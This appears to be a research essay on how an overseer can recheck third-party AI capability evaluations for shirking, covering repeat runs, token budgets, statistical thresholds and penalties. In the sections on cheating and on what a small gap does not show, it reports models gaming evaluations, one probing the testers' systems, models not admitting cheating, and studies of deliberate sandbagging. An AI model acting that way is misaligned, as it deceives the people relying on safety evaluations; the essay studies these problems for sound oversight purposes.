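Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. That is sensible advice for anyone using a report to decide whether today's model is safe. But later changes to the system don't affect whether the evaluator did its job.

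A recheck can wait for months if a copy of the model has been preserved, because stored weights don't change. The rechecks in Gujarat had to follow quickly, with a median delay of 10 days, because factories can change what they emit from one week to the next. Other evidence about the original evaluation doesn't last as well as the weights, since staff leave, old software stops working, and it becomes harder to establish which methods a diligent evaluator would have known about.

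Without a copy of the model, the overseer can repeat the test on the same version only until the next update. The monitoring studies give a rough idea of how soon that comes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in about 43 years of combined observation across 189 services, a rate at which 13% of services would change within 60 days. The follow-up study found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days, which implies about 33% within 60 days. Most of the changes in the first study affected open models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 services, so the risk varies widely between companies.

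An update should not cancel a pending check. If it did, and a third of models changed before the overseer could redo the test, the effective sampling rate would fall from 0.1 to about 0.067 and the penalty would have to rise to $1.2 million. Even these figures assume that updates arrive by chance. A developer pleased with a low score could prevent every check of its models by releasing a small update whenever the overseer selected one of its evaluations. Even without the developer's help, an evaluator could safely shirk on a model it knew was due for replacement in three weeks.

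If the overseer stopped retesting models that nobody uses any more, evaluators would soon learn which jobs they could neglect. That is a reason to keep doing these retests, even at $150,000 each.

The rules should instead penalize whoever was responsible for keeping the missing version. If the developer has lost its copy, the original report could lapse, and the developer would have to suspend the product, or any successor released based on that report, until it passed a new evaluation. Paying for a new evaluation would hardly trouble a large company, but a suspension would. The rules should not penalize the evaluator for the developer's failure, although the overseer could still use the fallback to check the evaluator's work.

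Evaluators, too, could avoid a second test. One could build the first test around a live website or an outside service that is likely to disappear, and then say that nobody can repeat the result. The overseer can prevent this by refusing to accept a report until the evaluator has supplied an archived environment in which the test runs.

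## Redoing the test with more effort

The repeat run and the standard-effort run are useful even when the original model has been preserved. Together with a third, stronger run, they let the overseer separate the effect of the evaluator's effort from the effect of the overseer's own extra effort.

| Run | Method and budget | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | Exactly what the evaluator declared | Whether the evaluator did the work it reported |
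| Standard-effort run | What a diligent evaluator had available at the time under the same contract | Whether that work was adequate |
| Stronger run | The best methods and largest budget the overseer has now | What the model can do, as far as anybody can currently tell |

Suppose the evaluator reported that a model solved 20% of the tasks, and the repeat run scores 21%, the standard-effort run 38% and the third run 60%. The repeat score is close to the reported one, which suggests that the evaluator ran the test it described. The 17-point gap between the repeat and standard-effort runs may reflect poor effort. The remaining 22 points come from methods or money the evaluator never had, so they matter to whoever decides on the model's release but shouldn't affect the penalty. If the repeat run had scored 35%, the evaluator would probably have done less than it declared.

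METR's elicitation guidelines propose something close to a standard-effort run. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that another team probably couldn't improve it much. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation under them.

A test can be repeated only if the evaluator recorded the full method, which often does not happen. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of test results and found that 42 did not report a token limit and 28 did not report how many answers the model could submit.

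### Two early cases

A second team raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, starting with a repeat of the original test. Meta had published *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests on which no model did very well, in April 2024. Some of the tests gave the model a program's source code and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw. The model had to reply with only the answer, so it could not reason in writing or try anything out.

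Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran two groups of these tests with Meta's prompt. They then used their own software, Naptime, which let the model browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores, where 1 is a perfect result:

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected |
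|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | |
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt with better crash detection, 1 attempt | | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (with better crash detection in the memory tests) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

In the buffer overflow tests, the tools made most of the difference, since one attempt with Naptime did far better than 20 without it. In the memory corruption tests, the rise from the published 0.16 to 0.76 overstates the gain from elicitation. The first doubling, from 0.16 to 0.32, came from detecting crashes more reliably, a change to the test that did not help the model. Glazunov and Brand also found that some of the problems had an unintended easy solution, and removing it lowered the highest score from 0.76 to 0.55.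 On the corrected tests, with the same crash detection throughout, tools and extra attempts together raised the score by 0.29.

In the second case, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that their agent solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles. Earlier teams had reported 29%, 40% and 72%. These scores are not directly comparable, because the earlier teams used different models and Palisade left out 15 of the 100 puzzles, mostly because they relied on web pages that no longer existed. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 puzzles in the original test and 40 of the remaining 85 in Palisade's basic set-up, so its score rose from 40% to 47% even though it solved no more puzzles.

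GPT-4o provides a fairer comparison. It solved 26 of the 85 puzzles in one attempt with the basic set-up, and 79 with better agent software and up to five attempts. Some of these may have been in its training data. When the team told an agent to submit answers without doing the puzzles, it got nine right, although seven of those looked easy.

Meta had disclosed how it tested the models, and the later teams had better methods, so neither case is evidence of shirking. Since then, testers have moved to harder tasks. Palisade invited outside teams to compete at building hacking agents, and *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that an entry run by Palisade's own staff came second among the AI teams. *ExploitGym* contains 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, including flaws in the Linux kernel, and the best models can exploit some of them.

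### Token budgets

Evaluators can add effort in several ways, and a larger token budget is the one with the best evidence. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public tests. Each model ran every task ten times, five with automatic feedback on whether each answer was right and five without it. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond the top of the range typical of published tests.

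| Test | Subject | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

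The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The small gains on software were measured from budgets that were already large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on the two software tests by about 25%, so most of the benefit seems to come in the first several million tokens.

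Models can solve more hacking tasks when given much larger budgets. In work with the testing company Irregular, AISI found that about 8% of its cyber tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A tight limit affects results most on the longest tasks. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

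In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget raised the score by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model's score rises from 5% to 30% when its budget grows 25-fold, which is a little over 5 points per doubling. If an evaluator secretly halved the agreed budget, the score would therefore drop by only about 5 points, and chance could easily produce a difference that small on a few dozen tasks. Checking logs of the tokens used would detect this shirking much more reliably than getting a second score.

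Extra budget doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's budget on software tasks, from 8 million to 32 million tokens, barely changed the result. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that longer runs eventually stopped helping the ten models it covered, although it didn't test methods that compress the text of a run. AISI thinks extra compute is most useful where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack.

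Models may also leave much of a budget unused, so a generous limit doesn't guarantee a thorough test. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the METR researcher joelbkr describes a test that allows agents ten hours to train a model, although several stop after two to four.

The right budget for the standard-effort run depends on when the first test was done. AISI and Irregular say that larger token budgets rarely changed cyber results until about November 2025, so an evaluator that stopped at a few million tokens before then was following normal practice. An evaluator that stopped there in late 2026 should at least have checked whether the score was still rising, since a 50-million-token attempt costs about $10.

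A large budget helps little, however, if the model loses track of its work. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, in some cases about 200,000 tokens. Compaction gets around this limit by replacing the earlier part of a run with a summary that the model writes. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it whenever the text reached 130,000 tokens. Compaction takes few extra tokens and comes with Inspect, AISI's free testing software, so by 2026 a diligent evaluator should have used it for any long task. A bad summary can lose an important detail, though, so the overseer should record which compaction method each run used.

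### Attempts, agent software and prompts

The effect of extra attempts depends on how the test counts them. If the score is the average success rate, they make it more precise but not higher. If one success is enough, and a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success, while two attempts have a 36% chance. A repeat run should therefore expose an evaluator that made far fewer attempts than it declared.

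Splitting a fixed budget among many short attempts can also change the score. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, using ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose by only 3 points, and three of the six models did worse. The cost of extra attempts rises roughly in proportion to their number, so the evaluator and its client should agree on the number in advance. Recent work commonly uses five attempts per task.

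The two sides also need to agree on whether the model is told when an answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 25 points with that feedback and 9 points without it. A hacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked, so feedback is realistic in a cyber test, but someone following a model's advice on biology may have no such check. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found that models often produced a correct answer in one of several attempts but failed to pick it out.

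The agent software around the model can matter as much as the budget. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three agent programs on everyday tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. One program was a simple loop, one planned the whole task first, and one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scores differed by 28 points, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6. The Opus figure leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14. The simple loop also had a different web tool, which may explain part of the difference.

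Specialised software doesn't guarantee a better score. METR compared its general-purpose agents with Claude Code and Codex, which had been tuned for their developers' own models, and found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Starace notes that METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning agent software for two models. Such skilled labour is expensive, and a shirking evaluator would probably cut it first. For the standard-effort run, a well-known public agent with suitable tools seems a fair minimum. The overseer should use custom software only if the contract paid for it or the evaluator already had it.

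Trying different prompts takes less labour and can still have a large effect. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. A diligent evaluator should notice when the instructions leave out something so basic.

But an expert prompt can also lower a model's score. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares a simple request to reason step by step with a more elaborate set of rules. The rules raised GPT-4o's score from 93% to 97% on a sample of 100 problems, but on the full set they lowered GPT-5's by about 2 points. An overseer therefore can't assume that the most elaborate prompt represents the most effort. METR's guidelines recommend trying changes on separate practice tasks, which also keeps the evaluator from fitting its prompts to the real test.

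### Help from the developer

An outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation for some methods, such as testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. For METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer restrictions. METR's guidelines advise evaluators not to count refusals as a lack of ability, since a small amount of further training is likely to remove them.

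Running the unrestricted version requires little more from the evaluator than running the restricted one, so an evaluator that had access to it and didn't use it should explain why. If the developer refused the evaluator access, the standard-effort run should also use the restricted version, but the overseer can still use the unrestricted version for the stronger run.

Further training goes beyond removing refusals. In 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become once anyone could download and modify them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and separately on hacking challenges. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025),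 the larger model stayed below the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber risk even after this training.

Hardly any outside evaluator could have matched that work, which used OpenAI's own training software and expertise. METR's guidelines do call for at least basic training of the model in following instructions and using tools. That is reasonable when the evaluator has the weights, or when the developer lets it train a closed model. Training on dangerous tasks, however, belongs in the stronger run unless the contract says otherwise. The case for including it is strongest for downloadable models, because an attacker could train them the same way.

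### Successes obtained by cheating

A second run can also score higher because the model cheated more often. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. Cheating in this sense doesn't require an intention to deceive. CAISI found that GPT-5 looked up the answers to hacking puzzles in online write-ups. GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding.

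CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% or less of its records from two well-known tests, but in 4.8% of those from an internal cyber test. These figures are minimums, since its search may have missed some cases. Failed attempts are much more common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat. When a configuration mistake made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

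The way cheating is scored can greatly affect a comparison. METR estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours, beyond the range its tests can measure reliably, when it counted cheating as success. An evaluator and an overseer using different rules could therefore report results more than 20 times apart from the same transcripts.

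Longer runs probably give a model more chances to find a loophole. The overseer's extra effort could therefore create a false gap between the two scores, even when both sides use the same rule for cheating, if they miss some of it. The evaluator's transcripts need the same scrutiny as the overseer's, because if cheating inflated the evaluator's score, the two results could agree even though the evaluator did too little work.

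Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. Reading every transcript by hand would take too long on a large test, and spot checks can miss rare cases. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using several AI reviewers to flag suspicious runs, giving them the intended solution to each task, and having people confirm what they find.

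The reviewers should also look for faults that lowered a score. AISI found refusals and faulty use of tools when it analysed 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests (*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*). Such faults in the first run could explain part of a gap between the two scores, and a diligent evaluator might have spotted them.

Once the reviewers confirm a case of cheating, the overseer must decide how to score it. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Excluding such cases can remove the hardest tasks. When METR excluded them for GPT-5.6 Sol, it lost all its data on several informative long tasks, and its estimate became 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. It is better to close the loophole and redo the affected tasks with both the evaluator's method and standard effort,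 much as Glazunov and Brand reran their corrected tests.

### Keeping the first result secret

People who know the first score may, without meaning to, keep working until they beat it, or look harder for mistakes that lowered their own score. When METR compared agent software, a researcher looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's usual agents, and found that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. Correcting those scores was sensible, but an overseer that searched only the tasks on which its own result was lower would raise its score while leaving similar mistakes in the evaluator's run uncorrected.

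The team doing the repeat run needs the evaluator's method but not the score. A separate team should do the standard-effort run without seeing the method or the score, because knowing the method might tempt it to copy the evaluator's choices or deliberately improve on them. This second team needs the contract and a list of the methods available at the time. The overseer should fix the budget, the number of attempts and the rules for repeating failed runs before work starts. METR's guidelines warn that evaluators could misuse their freedom to exclude or repeat runs to lower a score. An overseer could also misuse that freedom to raise a score.

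Reviewers should receive the transcripts from all the runs mixed together, with the labels removed. They may still recognise a run by its length or software, but they can at least apply the same rules to each run before anyone compares the totals.

The first score will be harder to keep from the second team if the developer has already announced it or released the model. The second team may also guess that the score was low, since the scheme mostly rechecks reassuring reports. Rechecking some reports that found a dangerous ability would make that guess less reliable, but would require a few extra rechecks.

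The stronger run doesn't need the same secrecy. Once the other scores are final, the team doing it can study every earlier failure and try to fix it, because the aim is to find out what the model can do.

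## Deciding whether a gap shows shirking

Suppose the evaluator reported that a model solved 20% of the 100 tasks in a test, and the model hasn't changed since. The overseer's repeat run scores 21%, the standard-effort run 35% and the stronger run 48%. The 28-point gap between the reported score and the stronger run has three parts.

| Scores compared | Difference | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
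| Reported score and repeat run | 1 point | Chance |
| Repeat run and standard-effort run | 14 points | The evaluator's effort |
| Standard-effort run and stronger run | 13 points | Methods or money the evaluator did not have |

Only the 14 points should count towards a penalty. The last 13 points tend to grow the longer the overseer waits, because testing methods keep improving. The tools that lifted GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71% came out two months after the original test. If the overseer penalised the whole 28 points, an evaluator's fine would depend partly on what other people had invented since it finished the job.

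The overseer measures the 14 points from its own repeat run, not from the reported score. It can do both of its runs on the same machines with the same scoring, so any peculiarity of the evaluator's equipment affects neither of its scores.

### How much of a gap is chance

Repeated runs of the same test under identical settings give different scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature on 500 programming tasks, running each combination ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, which would be about 3.4 points on a test with 100 such tasks. Scores on single long tasks vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run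 and 0.10 in another.

To judge a gap, the overseer compares it with its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result. If the overseer treats the two runs as independent, the standard error for scores p₁ and p₂ on n tasks is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For a rise from 20% to 30% on 100 tasks, the standard error is about 6 points. The rise is therefore 1.6 standard errors, a ratio that statisticians call z. Chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 5% of the time. With 400 tasks, the standard error halves to 3 points and z rises to 3.3. Chance would then produce a rise at least that large about once in 2,000 tries.

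The overseer can learn more from the same 100 tasks by matching the results task by task. Many tasks are so easy or so hard that the model gets the same result in both runs, and these say nothing about the gap. Suppose the second run solves 15 tasks that the first run failed, and fails 5 that the first run solved. If neither method were better, the 20 changes should split about evenly. Instead,

z = (15 − 5) / √(15 + 5) ≈ 2.2

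The same ten-point rise is now harder to put down to luck.

Making more attempts at each task also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how far apart two models must score on a set of 164 programming problems for the difference to be statistically significant. The gap must be 11 points if the tester compares only the totals, 8 points with matching, and 2 to 4 points with both matching and averaging over many attempts. Two runs of one model should resemble each other more than runs of two different models, so matching may help an overseer even more.

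Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest gap that a matched comparison will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / n]

Here ω² is how much the true gap varies from task to task, σ² is the randomness in each run's answers, and K is the number of attempts per task. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest detectable gap is 13.2 points with one attempt in each run and 7.5 points with ten. If the overseer made ten attempts but had only one from the evaluator, the smallest detectable gap would be 10.8 points. The overseer can avoid this limit by using the repeat run to collect as many attempts with the evaluator's method as it needs.

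The term ω² matters for predicting how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. An overseer asking only whether the evaluator did its job on these particular tasks can leave it out, which lowers the smallest detectable gap with ten attempts each to 3.6 points. An overseer who redid only a sample of the tasks and wants to draw conclusions about the rest has to include ω².

These formulas all assume that the tasks are independent. If a test has five questions about each of 20 programs, one good idea about a program may be enough to answer all five. In the worst case, the 100 tasks carry only as much information as 20, and the z of 2.2 drops to 1.0. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. Repeated attempts at one task are related in the same way, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks do not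 count as 500 independent tasks.

An overseer that makes many comparisons will also find some large gaps by chance. With a false alarm rate of 5%, rechecking 100 diligent evaluations would produce five flags on average, and the deterrence condition already accounts for these. It doesn't account for the extra false alarms that arise when an overseer searches a single recheck for a group of tasks with a large gap. If the overseer tests ten groups separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The overseer should either specify the comparison in advance or use a 0.5% false alarm rate for each group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, handles matched results, related tasks and multiple comparisons, using methods that are all decades old.

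### Choosing the threshold for a flag

Two diligent teams will get different scores even without chance, because they make different reasonable choices about prompts and tools. Suppose chance alone would give the gap a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and these choices alone would give it one of 4. The combined standard deviation is √(4.5² + 4²), or about 6 points. Suppose shirking lowers the score by 15 points on average. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the overseer's threshold determines both the detection probability, d, and the false alarm rate, a. The penalties below are for a sampling rate of 0.1.

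| Overseer flags gaps above | d | a | Smallest penalty that deters | Diligent evaluator's expected loss per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 95% | 20% | $800,000 | $16,000 |
| 10 points | 80% | 5% | $800,000 | $4,000 |
| 15 points | 50% | 0.6% | $1.2 million | $750 |
| 20 points | 20% | 0.04% | $3.0 million | $130 |

The 10-point threshold gives the values of d and a used in the running example. A stricter threshold of 5 points catches more shirking, but the required penalty stays the same because false alarms rise by as much as detections. It also costs diligent evaluators four times as much. A more lenient threshold of 15 points protects them well but requires a penalty 50% larger. The overseer should therefore set the threshold as high as evaluators' ability to pay allows. If they can lose $1.2 million on a case, 15 points is better than 10.

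On these figures, an overseer that counts the 13 points from the stronger run would flag 69% of diligent evaluations at a 10-point threshold. Deterrence would then require a penalty of about $2.0 million, and a diligent evaluator would expect to lose $135,000 on a job that costs $100,000 to carry out.

Extra attempts are a better way to improve the table. If the overseer made enough of them to remove chance, the remaining standard deviation would be 4 points. At a 10-point threshold, d would rise to 89%, a would fall to 0.6%, and the diligent evaluator's expected loss would drop from $4,000 to about $420. Over 40 evaluations a year, this would save about $143,000, or $36,000 for each of the four rechecks. That would pay for 3,600 attempts per recheck at $10 each.

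The spreads and the 15 points are invented, so a real overseer would have to measure its own. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this for tests of whether a model's behaviour has changed. It first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then tests models altered by a known amount. An overseer could likewise repeat some thorough evaluations with a known amount of effort removed, such as half the budget or all the work on prompts. The share of these it flagged would estimate d.

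### Who has to explain the gap

The overseer should have to prove that it tested the same model on the same tasks, that the gap exceeds the threshold, and that the standard-effort run used only methods and money covered by the contract. The evaluator should then have to explain the gap, because it holds the records of what it did. If the overseer had to explain the gap too, evaluators would gain by keeping poor records.

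The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, already advises outside evaluators to keep good records. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping full logs and recording the model version, provider, code version and settings, including any settings tried and rejected. An evaluator that did this would have most of the evidence it needs.

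| The evaluator's explanation | Scores it could explain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its machines had too little memory or time | Reported score and repeat run | Error logs |
| Somebody has since repaired faulty tasks | Reported score and repeat run | Version of the test |
| The provider served a degraded copy of the model | Reported score and repeat run | A trial run compared with published scores |
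| The contract limited the budget or access | Repeat and standard-effort runs | The contract |
| The better method was not yet known | Repeat and standard-effort runs | Date of publication |
| It tried the better method without success | Repeat and standard-effort runs | Logs of the failed trials |

The first two explanations can account for large differences. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks, under different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended resources mainly reduced crashes. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks in ways that tighter limits had ruled out. Anthropic adds that outside evaluators can't easily protect themselves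 from such effects, since they don't control the servers that run the model. But almost 6% of tasks failed because of the equipment under the strictest limits, and a diligent evaluator should notice that many crashes.

Repairs to the test can matter even more. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, some of which had instructions that didn't match the scoring or depended on outside software that had changed. One model and agent, both unchanged, then scored 12.1 points higher. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the ranking of 19 agents hardly moved after the repairs. That is reassuring for a leaderboard, but a safety threshold depends on the score itself. An overseer that used the repaired version for its repeat run might wrongly conclude that the evaluator had lied about its method.

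Disputes about the budget are harder to settle from published guidance. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and what an evaluator short of money should prioritize. The contract therefore has to state the budget. Where it doesn't, the overseer can check whether the score had levelled off when the evaluator stopped. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" in this way. An evaluator can reasonably defend its spending if its results had been flat for some time, but not if it stopped with half its budget unspent while the score was still climbing.

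### Appeals and repeated flags

A flag is weaker evidence of shirking when shirking is rare, so the overseer should trust a single flag less as the scheme deters more shirking. Suppose evaluators shirk on 2% of evaluations and the overseer rechecks 1,000. With the running example's rates, the overseer flags 16 of the 20 shirked evaluations and 49 of the 980 diligent ones, so three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. If evaluators shirked on 30% of evaluations, only 13% of the flags would be false alarms.

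An evaluator should be able to see the transcripts and settings of every run and appeal to people who took no part in the recheck. If the evaluator disputes the size of the gap, a new team can redo both the repeat run and the standard-effort run without knowing the earlier scores. Redoing only the standard-effort run would leave any bad luck in the repeat run uncorrected. Making the loser pay for the appeal would discourage routine appeals, but it might also deter a small firm with a good case.

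Before imposing a heavy penalty, such as loss of accreditation, the overseer should look for a pattern. Suppose that after a flag, the overseer redoes three more of the evaluator's recent reports, drawn at random, and imposes the penalty only if it flags at least two of them. An evaluator that shirks on everything fails this second stage 90% of the time, and a diligent one 0.7% of the time. A penalty of about $840,000, charged each time an evaluator failed both stages, would deter habitual shirking. That is only slightly more than the penalty needed without the second stage, but a diligent evaluator's expected loss would fall from $4,000 to about $30 per evaluation. Each set of follow-up checks costs $450,000, but a diligent evaluator would trigger one only about every five years.

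An evaluator that shirked only once would almost always pass the second stage, so the overseer still needs to be able to impose fines in individual cases, after a hearing, to deter occasional shirking. An evaluator that does only a few jobs a year may also have too few recent reports to show a pattern.

### Evaluators that tried and failed

The evaluator may have worked hard and still got a poor result. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent and don't transfer well between models and tasks. A team that is good at cyber tests may do badly on biology, or on a new model that responds to different prompts.

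The overseer cannot tell poor skill from poor effort by the scores alone, so it has to look at the logs. An unskilled but diligent evaluator should have records of many experiments that didn't work, while a shirker will have tried little. But a shirker could spend a few thousand dollars on pointless runs to make the logs look busy while saving far more on engineers' time. It could also have an AI model write up experiments that never took place. To check for both, the overseer can repeat a few of the listed experiments and ask the staff why they tried them.

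A competence test before accreditation would remove an honest but unskilled evaluator sooner and more cheaply than penalties would. The overseer could give applicants a model whose score under standard effort it already knows and see how close they get. One could argue that the reason for a gap doesn't matter, because a weak test is equally dangerous whether the evaluator shirked or lacked skill, and a penalty for bad results would push evaluators to hire better people. In the running example, an honest evaluator whose work the overseer flagged half the time would expect to lose $40,000 per evaluation and would soon have to improve or leave, but it might do dozens of bad evaluations first.

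### Testing too much and overstating danger

If the overseer penalises only scores that are too low, evaluators have a reason to raise their scores. Some will do more testing than the contract requires, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary scans. In the running example, false alarms cost a diligent evaluator $4,000 per evaluation, so a risk-neutral one would spend no more than that to avoid them. With the 5-point threshold, it might spend up to $16,000, or $640,000 a year over 40 evaluations. Some of the extra testing may find real abilities, but the evaluator will direct it at whatever it knows the overseer checks.

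Overstating the model's ability is worse, since it can hold back a harmless model and make real warnings less credible. A shirker might get 20% from a quick test, guess that a thorough one would give 35%, and report 34%. The standard-effort run would seem to confirm the report, but the repeat run would score about 20% and expose the guess. The overseer should therefore treat a reported score well above the repeat run's score as seriously as one well below it.

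An evaluator can also inflate a score while following its declared method, by adjusting its prompts on the same tasks that it reports. The International Network lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The repeat run would reproduce the inflated score, so the overseer would have to try the same prompts on new tasks to detect the problem. The overseer must also avoid the same mistake, because tuning its own standard-effort run on the test tasks would create a gap unrelated to the evaluator.

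Developers provide some protection against exaggeration, because they have a strong reason to challenge a result that delays a release and they can run the model themselves.

### What a small gap does not show

The true gap may be larger than a small measured one. If the overseer measures a gap of 2 points with a standard error of 4.5, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −7 to 11 points. When a test finds no change, Kaplan recommends stating how large a change could have gone undetected. An overseer that clears an evaluator should likewise state how large a gap it could have missed.

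Even a precisely measured gap near zero shows only that the two teams got about the same score. They may have used the same testing software, read the same papers and stopped at the same budget. Barnett and Thiergart's point that evaluations can't set an upper limit on a model's ability applies to two matching low scores as much as to a single low score.

Two diligent teams can also agree and both be wrong if they use the same misleading setting. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested it on other subjects. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Two teams that both left reasoning on would have missed the change.

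Using the same AI model to grade both runs makes the gap more reliable, because consistent grading errors largely cancel when the overseer subtracts one score from the other. But it has a similar drawback, since both scores will be too low if the grader fails to recognise a certain kind of success.

The most worrying possibility is that the model underperforms on purpose in both tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained some of five models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team judged one of the five models correctly at first, and two once it could train them. Trying different prompts did not reliably uncover hidden ability. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of the models that were holding back, but it sometimes improved the honest models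 too. The exercise was small, and models that learned to underperform in some other way might be easier or harder to catch.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) calls methods for detecting such behaviour underdeveloped. It examines the idea from psychology that someone who scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test must know the answers and be avoiding them. Small models told to do badly tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the correct answers, so they did not score well below chance.

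A large jump in performance after extra training gives the overseer a reason to investigate the model, but it is evidence against the evaluator only if the contract required that training.

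## Who does the checking, and what keeps the overseer diligent

The scheme depends on the overseer rechecking as many evaluations as it announced and working hard on each one. But the overseer is as tempted to save effort as the evaluators are.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs access to the tested model, at least as much skill as the evaluator, enough money, and the power to penalize an evaluator who shirks.

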